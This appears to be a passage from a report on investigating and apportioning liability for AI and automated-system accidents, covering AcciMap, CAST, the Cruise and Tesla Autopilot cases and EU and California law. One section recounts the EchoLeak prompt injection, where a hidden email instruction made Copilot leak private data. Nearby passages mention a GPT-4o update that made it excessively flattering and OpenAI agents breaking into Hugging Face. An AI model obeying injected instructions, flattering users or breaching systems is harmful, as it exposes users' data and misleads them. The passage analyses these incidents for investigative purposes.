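Something can count as a contributing factor because it contributed to another one, so investigators can work back to managers and regulators one link at a time. In a case like the launch example, suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that the managers would have accepted the safety team's objection without commercial pressure. If they had, there is a 75 per cent chance that engineers would have found the fault, and if the engineers had found it, a 75 per cent chance that this would have prevented the injury. Every link passes the threshold, so the pressure is a contributing factor. But the chance that removing the pressure would have prevented the injury in this way is only about 42 per cent, which is too low for a civil court that applies the but-for test.

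This rule is reasonable for prevention, since pressure that probably distorted one decision may distort many others. It also means that a claimant's lawyer cannot assume the bureau's contributing factors are legal causes.

The bureau has a category, "other factors that increased risk", for problems that do not meet the definition but that people should know about. Under the original launch formula, the overruled objection and the concealed failure would each belong there, because either would have led to the harm without the other. The bureau can publish them and recommend changes without finding that either was a cause.

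### AcciMap and CAST

Jens Rasmussen devised the AcciMap, a diagram that arranges the factors behind an accident in layers. Physical events and equipment are at the bottom. Above them are the people directly involved, then technical managers, company leaders, regulators and government. The investigator starts with the harm, places each factor in its layer, and draws an arrow wherever one factor helped to produce another.

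In the launch example, the map would run upwards from the patient's injury to the assistant's dangerous advice, then to the overruled objection and the concealed failure. The decision to launch early would be a level higher, perhaps with an arrow from a rival's announcement. The map might also include a regulator that never required tests before release.

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator works in five steps:

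1. Define the system, the hazard and the events, and write down the questions that the events raise.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who was supposed to control what, and what information they received in return.
3. For each person, organisation and machine, work out why its control failed, including what it knew and why its actions seemed sensible at the time.
4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or a weak safety culture.
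5. Recommend changes and check later whether they worked.

In the launch example, a CAST investigator would ask why one employee could hide a failed test. If results reached the managers only through that employee, the company had no independent check, and replacing the employee would leave the same weakness. The investigator would also ask what the managers believed when they overruled the safety team. They may have thought the assistant had passed every test.

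Both methods make it harder for investigators to stop at the person closest to the accident. However, the evidence is usually weaker for causes at higher levels. Logs can show what advice the assistant gave, but it is much harder to show that a missing regulation led a particular company to launch early. The diagrams use the same arrows for links documented in an email and links that are only plausible guesses.

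### The case against root causes

Root cause analysis is common in hospitals and factories. A team establishes a timeline, asks why the harmful event happened, then asks why that cause arose, and continues until it reaches a cause it thinks the organisation should correct. In its well-known version, Toyota suggests asking "why" five times.

Dekker objects that accidents have no root cause to find. Rasmussen had observed in a 1990 paper that investigators tend to stop at a familiar cause they already know how to fix. In the concealed test case, a personnel department may stop at the employee's dishonesty and recommend dismissal, while a software engineer may stop at the lack of an automatic report.

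Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight Swedish investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They found that each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen affected which causes its users would look for.

Investigators can also disagree when they use the same method. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested the Australian military's version of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, poor supervision and organisational influences. Staff at an air traffic control unit agreed poorly with one another about the same incidents, and with their own earlier answers when they repeated the exercise months later. A 2015 review of HFACS was more favourable, although two of its three authors had created the system.

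Such studies may understate the problem, because participants usually classify a report someone else wrote. Real investigators must also decide what evidence to collect and whom to believe. After an EgyptAir flight crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs. Egypt's aviation authority, which examined much of the same evidence, blamed a mechanical fault.

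An organisation cannot correct everything, so someone has to choose what to correct. This is the usual defence of root cause analysis, but the choice need not depend on which cause is deepest. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that their recommendations also depended on considerations such as cost and whether the recipient was likely to accept them. These are good reasons for choosing a remedy, but they are not evidence about what caused the accident.

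Calling something a root cause does not make the remedy effective. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from one American hospital system. Training was the most common type of solution, at 20 per cent, and similar events recurred despite repeated analyses. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation proposed a revised method, RCA2, in which teams rank remedies by strength. Redesigning equipment so that a mistake is impossible counts as strong, while telling staff to be careful counts as weak. Strength seems a better basis for choosing a remedy than how far back investigators traced the causes.

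### Tracing an AI agent's failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on HFACS and similar methods to divide the possible causes of AI agents' failures into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that it thinks as people do.

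One example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information, and Microsoft fixed the fault after they reported it.

| Type of factor | What public information suggests | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copilot's surrounding software neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the leak | Documentation of the defences, and a log of changes to them |
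| Contextual | An attacker could put instructions in an inbox that Copilot read | The email, the prompts that the software built from it, and the outputs |
| Cognitive | Copilot did not recognise the instructions as malicious, or recognised them and complied | The model's written reasoning |

The two possible cognitive errors call for different remedies. If Copilot did not recognise the attack, it needed better detection, but that would have helped little if it recognised the attack and complied. Investigators might be able to tell which error occurred from the written reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

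System factors can also combine to cause an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said several changes had each looked beneficial, but might together have "played a part in tipping the scales". An investigator who tested each change separately could have found no problem with any of them. To find a joint cause, investigators need a full list of the changes and enough access to test them in combination.

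Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports identify the exact model version, the tools and any non-sensitive run settings. They also recommend that developers keep full activity logs and other sensitive records for investigators who ask for them. Developers may not store these records long enough for investigators to use them. When the paper was written, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for the companies to keep nothing by default.

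HFACS has a level for organisational influences, but the AI framework has no equivalent. Its system factors include poor training data, but not the decision to launch before anyone had checked the data. An investigator could apply the framework correctly to the launch example without mentioning the launch date, the objection or the concealed test. Sidhu and colleagues list records that would help fill this gap, including registers of the risks a company assumed, descriptions of who oversaw the system, and the routes by which staff sought approval or raised concerns. Adding these to the technical logs would let investigators extend the analysis to managers.

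### Hospital reviews for clinical AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues discuss a death or complication to learn from it. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for AI tools that clinicians use. Staff detect a problem, record the basic facts and preserve the evidence. A panel from several professions then reviews the case, and a named person becomes responsible for the remedy.

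The panel classifies each case by trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. In one illustration, a doctor asks a model about a new patient's prescription for methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients normally take once a week. The outside records omit the frequency, and the pill bottle is wrongly labelled "daily". The model recommends a refill for daily use, which could kill the patient. The trigger is the incomplete records and the wrong label, and the mechanism is the model's reliance on the label. The corrective actions include an automatic check on how often patients take the drug and a review by a pharmacist.

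With this format, reviewers don't have to choose between blaming the doctor and blaming the AI. They also record missing logs as a finding, which gives the hospital a reason to obtain better records from its supplier. The review is "blame-free but not accountability-free", and the people who run it should be independent of the AI's developers and vendors.

There is little evidence yet that the method works. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five cases, but both had co-written the paper, and the cases were illustrations, not full investigations of injuries. The paper does not explain how closely two descriptions had to match to count as agreement. Mui and colleagues call for testing across hospitals and AI tools. The method excludes patients who use consumer AI on their own, so it would cover the launch example only if clinicians were using the assistant.

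### Two reviews of the Cruise crash

After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent, whose report names Cruise as its client, analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) published both reviews in a filing with California's utilities commission, with much of Exponent's work blacked out.

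Police had already judged the hit-and-run driver "most at fault" in their report and also cited the pedestrian for a violation. Exponent focused on the robotaxi. The hit-and-run driver's Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi was tracking both the Nissan and the woman, but its software did not allow for a collision between them when it planned its path. Exponent called the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane a contributing factor.

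Exponent also estimated that a human driver would need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than a second to brake. By those estimates, a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. A computer can react faster than a person, however. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before contact, about two seconds after the Nissan hit her, but it started 0.25 seconds before contact.

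This calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first impact, and gives even less support to Cruise's public claim that the car "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent also noted that braking a little too late to avoid her might still have made the impact less severe, but it did not estimate by how much.

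Exponent's account of the dragging shows the problem with labelling one cause as the root. After mistaking the frontal collision for a side impact, the robotaxi tried to move to the outermost lane. It was already there, but a map error prevented the software from recognising this. According to Exponent, correcting either error should have kept the car where it was. Exponent called the first error the "root cause" and the map error a "contributing factor", but an engineer would want to correct both. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

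Quinn Emanuel investigated the incomplete disclosure by reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former employees and contractors. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met government officials on 3 October. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they generally waited for questions instead of mentioning it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Senior executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that left out the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

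Quinn Emanuel examined management's part in the disclosure and Exponent examined the software's part in the injury, but neither examined management's part in the injury. Quinn Emanuel left safety processes to people with engineering expertise, and Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from its review. Readers of both reviews still would not know why nobody had corrected the map or whether anyone had questioned the rule for side impacts. Neither review was designed to find out whether a Cruise manager had overruled a safety objection to that rule.

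Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that General Motors (GM), Cruise's parent, was also Quinn Emanuel's client. Quinn Emanuel's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, even though Cruise disclosed the dragging in its 30-day report to the federal road safety regulator only "at the urging of GM". Smith also describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Cruise's layoffs made the inquiry harder because some contractors who had been at the scene declined interviews after losing their jobs.

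These reviews are still useful. Quinn Emanuel had access to private messages that outsiders might have taken years to obtain, and it severely criticized Cruise's leaders. But it found that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, in its agreement with the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false report with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

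The two findings may be compatible. Quinn Emanuel's conclusion relied heavily on the attempts to show the video, while the charge concerned a written report that left out the dragging. A company may also have practical reasons to accept a charge it could have fought. Even so, few readers of the law firm's summary would have expected the admission.

### What the penalties covered

Cruise paid three main penalties, all concerning disclosure. Chapman (2024), in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported a $1.5 million penalty from the federal road safety regulator for failing to report the crash fully. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable, good-faith review, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

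The third penalty, from California's utilities commission, was $112,500. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the commission asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full facts. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise eventually paid the full $112,500, the maximum allowed.

The penalties total about $2.1 million, and none were for the collision, the map error or the dragging. Cruise addressed the engineering problem through a recall, changing the software that controls what its cars do after a collision.

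Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself and publishing the results. Such credit usefully encourages companies to investigate themselves, but it also rewards reviews whose scope the company chose. OpenAI's outside reviewers accepted similar limits on scope after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The NTSB relies on experts from the companies involved, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. For AI incidents, a regulator could similarly let the company pay for a review but set the questions itself.

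### Why safety findings stay out of court

American law bars the use of an NTSB accident report, including the board's analysis and finding of probable cause, in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident. Lawyers can still use the investigators' separate factual reports, and investigators can testify about what they observed. Australia excludes its transport safety bureau's reports from civil and criminal trials, though coroners may consider them. English law is more permissive. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), which arose from a fatal crash in a vintage biplane, the Court of Appeal allowed a passenger's family to rely on the official accident report and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it.

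The main argument for excluding investigation reports from lawsuits is that it encourages candour. A mechanic who may have left a bolt loose is more likely to say so if the report cannot be used to sue the airline. Exclusion also protects defendants from conclusions that investigators reached for another purpose, without cross-examination and sometimes with a looser definition of cause. Jurors might treat an official list of contributing factors as a verdict.

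The cost falls mainly on injured people and their families, who must pay experts to repeat an analysis that the public has already funded. In the United States, they also start at a disadvantage, because the manufacturer's engineers may have taken part in the investigation while the families' experts could not. It is hard to measure how much exclusion increases candour. The American compromise still seems sensible, because it keeps the board's opinions out of court and leaves the facts available to both sides.

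Mui and colleagues note that material from the hospital reviews they propose could qualify for the legal protection that American hospitals receive for patient safety work. That protection does not cover the original medical records, so a patient who sues can still use them.

The NTSB publishes its reports, although claimants cannot use them in court. Lawyer–client privilege, which applied to the Quinn Emanuel report, instead allows a company to keep its lawyers' whole analysis secret unless it chooses to waive the privilege. Cruise waived it for the report and for certain messages to and from its in-house lawyers over about a month, but not for communications with outside law firms, consultants or General Motors. The public learned a good deal about the crash because Cruise chose to publish the report at a time when it badly needed to regain its permits.

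Separating facts from opinions works in aviation because the board collects the facts itself and normally publishes them. After an AI incident, most of the facts are in the company's logs. Legal privilege does not normally cover the logs themselves, and courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit. But if a patient takes two months to connect an illness to a chatbot's advice, the company may have already deleted the conversation under a routine 30-day policy.

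## How courts divide liability among several parties

Once a court holds several parties liable for one injury, it has to decide how much each pays and who bears the loss if one of them can't pay.

### One award, three defendants

Suppose a hospital offers the medical assistant from the launch example to its patients, and one of them suffers a $1 million loss. The developer carelessly overruled its safety team, an outside laboratory hid the failed test, and the hospital let patients use the assistant unsupervised. The patient also ignored a clear instruction to call a nurse. A jury assigns 50 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 per cent to the laboratory, and 10 per cent each to the hospital and the patient.

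Comparative fault reduces the patient's compensation by the patient's own share of the responsibility, leaving an award of $900,000. Most American states use some version of this rule. Many of them, though not California, award nothing to a claimant who bears more than about half of the responsibility.

The laboratory, which owes $300,000, then turns out to be insolvent. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient loses the $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $900,000 from any defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a contribution claim, but a claim against the laboratory would be worthless.

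Some states have compromise rules. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Others spread an insolvent defendant's share among everyone else at fault, including the claimant. The table assumes that $600,000 of the award is for economic losses, and that the developer and the hospital split any extra burden in proportion to their own shares.

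| Rule | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $500,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $666,667 | $133,333 | $800,000 |
| Missing share spread among all, including the patient | $714,286 | $142,857 | $857,143 |
| Joint and several liability | $750,000 | $150,000 | $900,000 |

The jury's findings are identical in every row. The rules differ only in who bears the risk that the laboratory can't pay.

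The argument for joint and several liability is that each defendant wrongfully helped cause the whole injury, so the defendants should bear the shortfall before the patient does. But if the developer went bankrupt too, the hospital would owe $900,000, nine times its own share. This could easily happen with AI, because a start-up with few assets may build a product on a large company's model and sell it to a large hospital. Businesses in such a chain often agree by contract who will finally pay. Their agreement can override the jury's percentages among the businesses, but it does not bind the patient.

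### What a percentage measures

Section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) gives two kinds of factor for jurors to consider when they set each party's percentage of responsibility. The first is the nature of each person's conduct, including whether they knew of the risk, were indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm, which depends on such things as how remote the conduct was and whether the harm matched the risk that the conduct created.

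The Restatement has no formula for combining how wrongful a party's conduct was with how closely it was connected to the injury. The laboratory's 30 per cent share could reflect very dishonest conduct that was only loosely connected to the injury, or mild carelessness that was closely connected to it. Researchers would therefore be wrong to treat the share as a measure of causal contribution.

The percentages also differ from Shapley shares, which depend only on how the factors combine. In the launch example, the early launch had the largest Shapley share, but section 8 divides responsibility only among people who are legally responsible. If launching early was lawful, it gets no percentage. The employee and the managers had equal Shapley shares, but a jury could assign the dishonest employee a much larger percentage than the managers.

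Because the percentages of fault must add up to 100, each additional wrongdoer can reduce what the others owe. Under several liability, a defendant therefore gains by blaming someone who is not in court. Florida lets juries assign a share of fault to such a person, and this greatly affected the best-known American verdict on a driver-assistance system.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on an unlit road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring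 Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share (Reuters, 2025). Tesla's share is $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Florida applies several liability in most injury cases. Under full joint and several liability, the same findings would have made Tesla liable for the whole $129 million.

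In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause and that no car at the time would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The evidence against him was strong. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew it was his job to react to stop signs. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake.

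The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design made McGee's carelessness more likely. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a county road. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months, and he often got it back by pulling over, shifting into Park and driving off again. Before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. McGee testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car.

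This account was weakest on what McGee would have done without Autopilot. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, thought that the stricter controls Tesla later introduced would probably have suspended his access to Autopilot by that day. But she conceded that she could only speculate about whether he would then have left his phone alone. The other expert, Alan Moore, agreed that drivers without Autopilot also get distracted and run the same stop sign.

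Judge Beth Bloom still let the jury decide. She ruled that an injury can have several proximate causes if each was substantial, and that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out with certainty that McGee would have reached for his phone anyway. That was reasonable before trial, when a judge must view the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, though it does not make the but-for claim strong. The plaintiffs' other theory avoids this problem, because a timely alarm could have prevented the crash regardless of why McGee was looking at the floor.

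That theory depended on what the technology could do in 2019. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested cars on a track belonging to Exponent, the consultancy that later analysed the Cruise crash. Bloom excluded his daytime tests, in which cars approached the back of a target in their own lane at 25 mph, but allowed night-time tests in which cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 60 mph. Harrington had switched off driver assistance in all the test cars, because Tesla said that McGee had overridden it with the accelerator. The plaintiffs said that the relevant safety features were still working, so the tests reproduced the crash only if the jury accepted Tesla's account.

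If the design did encourage McGee to look away, Tesla partly caused his distraction. Jurors could have accounted for this by assigning Tesla a higher percentage of fault, but the verdict doesn't show whether they did.

### The punitive award and the appeal

Tesla's 33 per cent share of fault may also reduce the punitive damages. Tesla argues that Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages that remain after the reduction for comparative fault. That would make the cap about $128 million and lower Tesla's total liability from $243 million to about $170 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be about $387 million and would not reduce the $200 million punitive award.

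*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), from the conservative Washington Legal Foundation, argues that the award has no legal basis and notes that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. That division of fault is a poor reason to reject punitive damages, which depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was, even if the driver's was worse. Tesla has a better argument in Florida's standard, which requires clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. A state appeals court had already rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on what Tesla calls a materially identical record.

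Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla and asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending after the July briefs, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

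Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the verdict a major vindication of the plaintiffs' theory but warned that it might not survive an appeal. Even if the verdict stands, it does not determine how other juries should divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law would treat McGee's 67 per cent differently. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product and a third party's conduct both caused an injury, the third party's share does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. On the Miami jury's findings, Tesla would have owed the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. Tesla would not have owed punitive damages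 under the directive, however, and European courts usually award much less for pain and grief.

That rule was already in the directive's 1985 predecessor. The main change for AI is that software now clearly counts as a product, unless it is free and open-source and nobody supplies it commercially. Both a model's maker and a company that integrates the model into its own product can be liable for defects in the model. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, and national law determines how they divide the compensation among themselves. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

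The claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless, but still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. Five presumptions make this easier:

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence when required to | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
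| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. In the launch example, a patient who had proved that the assistant gave dangerous answers about doses could use the fourth presumption if the injury was an overdose. The company might then rebut it by using its logs to show that the patient had never asked about doses.

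How much the last presumption helps depends on what "likely" means. If it means more likely than not, the presumption would add little in a country where claimants already win on the balance of probabilities, but it could matter a great deal in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true.

Under the directive, once claimants present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant material it holds. This would help a patient obtain the safety team's objection or a record of the failed test. It would not recover a conversation the company had already deleted, though the deletion might help show that proof was excessively difficult.

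The directive doesn't fully resolve cases in which two defects were each enough to cause the harm. In the earlier example of two emergency-call programs that both misjudged a heart attack, each maker might try to rebut the causal link by pointing out that the other program would have delayed the ambulance anyway. The rule on third parties defeats that argument only once a court accepts that both programs caused the delay, and national law still largely determines whether they did.

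There is also a gap for organisations that use AI but do not make it. The hospital in the worked example could be liable for careless supervision, but a claim against it would normally rest on national fault rules. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still bring fault-based claims, but they must rely on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

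### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or organisations. The medical company could argue that the patient never followed its assistant's advice to take a dangerous dose, that nobody could have foreseen that advice, or that the hospital was mostly to blame. It could not escape liability by arguing that the assistant had decided on its own to recommend the dose.

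The forbidden argument, that the model acted autonomously, will sometimes be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. For example, a defendant may argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted what the model did. This is an argument about foreseeability, but it relies on much the same facts as a claim about autonomy. Judges will have to stop lawyers from presenting autonomy claims as foreseeability arguments.

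California's AB 316 probably matters more for apportionment. If jurors could assign 40 per cent of the responsibility to the AI itself, the state's rules would leave 40 per cent of the award for pain and suffering unpaid, because software has no money. The statute preserves arguments about the fault of other persons and entities, so the sensible reading is that jurors must assign every share to someone who can be sued. It doesn't create a new duty of care or excuse the claimant from proving causation.

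### How people blame humans and machines

Experiments suggest that people judge humans and machines by different standards. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

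Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient on faulty automation and that regulators might need to set safety standards instead. The 67–33 split in *Benavides* fits their finding but is weak support for it, because McGee's behaviour was unusually careless and the same jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The study's participants also read a short scenario, without the internal documents and expert testimony that jurors receive at trial.

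Studies of medical AI have looked instead at whether to hold a doctor liable at all. In a randomised study published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 American adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. When an AI system had found the bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were about 79 and 64 per cent.

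The radiologist's mistake was the same in both versions. The AI's success is still relevant because it suggests that a careful reader could have seen the problem. But that success is weak evidence if the AI also flags many healthy scans. Bernstein and colleagues found that telling participants about the AI's error rate could help the radiologist, so courts have good reason to admit evidence of that rate.

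In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, about three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. Only slightly more than half did when the radiologist had read it once before and once after seeing the result. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring two readings, though this might slow its radiologists down without catching more disease.

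*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and whose patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting its advice reduced the physician's risk of liability. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce that risk. Tobia and colleagues expected lay judgments to matter because jurors help decide malpractice cases in the United States, but courts in some other countries rely on experts they appoint. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore extended the research across countries with a randomised trial.

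Participants in the medical experiments did not divide an award by percentage, so the results cannot show what share a jury would assign to an AI developer. They do show that a doctor's liability can change with what the AI recommended, even if the doctor makes the same mistake.

### Fault-based shares and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The alternative is for each party to pay a share based on its fault. Lawmakers can also combine the two, as Florida did when it let juries divide responsibility between a negligent driver and the maker of a defective car.

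A party that pays only a small share of the damages may have too little incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose a carmaker could spend $4 million on better driver monitoring to prevent $10 million of injuries in crashes that also involve careless drivers. If juries assign the company one-third of the responsibility, paying $3.3 million in damages is cheaper than improving the monitoring. If it had to compensate the victims in full, the company would improve the monitoring. The drivers' liability for the rest would not make up for the lost deterrence, since many drivers cannot pay large awards and already have strong reasons to avoid a crash.

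Strict liability also affects how widely a company uses a risky product. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980) that under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has little reason to consider selling fewer units or launching in fewer places. Under strict liability, it has to count that harm as a cost.

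Business groups argue that this cost will keep useful technology off the market. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, calls large awards for injuries from obvious human error an "innovation tax". It warns that carmakers may drop safety features rather than risk liability for not adding more. It adds that automatic braking for hazards outside a car's lane could make the car brake for no reason and cause a collision behind it.

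If a driver-assistance system prevents ten deaths and causes one, its maker may have to pay for the death the system caused, but is paid for the ten it prevented only through the price of the car. This is a good reason to compare a product's total harm with that of the alternatives before calling it defective.

The objection is less persuasive for two of the alleged defects in *Benavides*, the failures to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and to monitor drivers more closely. Tesla would not have had to abandon Autopilot to fix either one. The plaintiffs' experts said that Cadillac's system already had a road restriction in 2019. The Chamber replies that such features were not standard in the industry. Both may be right, because one company's design can show that a restriction was feasible without making it standard.

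Strict liability makes proof easier, but not as much as its name implies. The claimant no longer has to show that the managers were careless in overruling the safety team. But American courts often test a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which is close to asking whether the company designed it carefully. The claimant also still has to prove causation, often from records that the company holds. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher later retrieved it. Judge Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, according to Electrek. Two months earlier, Tesla had said in a motion that the court found no bad faith in its handling of evidence. The European directive's disclosure rules address this problem more directly than strict liability does.

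Dividing liability by fault seems fairer among defendants, because a careful hospital doesn't have to pay as much as a dishonest laboratory. But it seems less fair to an injured bystander such as Angulo, who receives a third of what the jury thought his injuries were worth even though he had no part in choosing the driver or the car.

The two principles can apply at different stages. A company that sells a defective product could compensate the victim in full, and then recover from the other wrongdoers in proportion to their responsibility. The company would then bear the risk that the others are insolvent, which it can insure against and reflect in its prices. This would be hard on a small developer whose customers misuse its product in ways it could not prevent, so courts would still need a meaningful test of defect and would still take victims' own carelessness into account.

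Strict liability would also affect what the public learns, because a claim can succeed without anyone examining the launch date or the overruled objection. Those facts would matter if the developer then sued the laboratory for contribution, but companies often settle such disputes privately.

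## The 2018 Uber test-car death under each scheme

One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber settled privately with her family, so no civil court examined the causes. The public still knows a great deal about them from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on 20 months of work with the car's data, its camera recordings and interviews with Uber's staff. Because the main facts are established, the case shows how much a finding about causes depends on the scheme used to reach it.

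### The last six seconds

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
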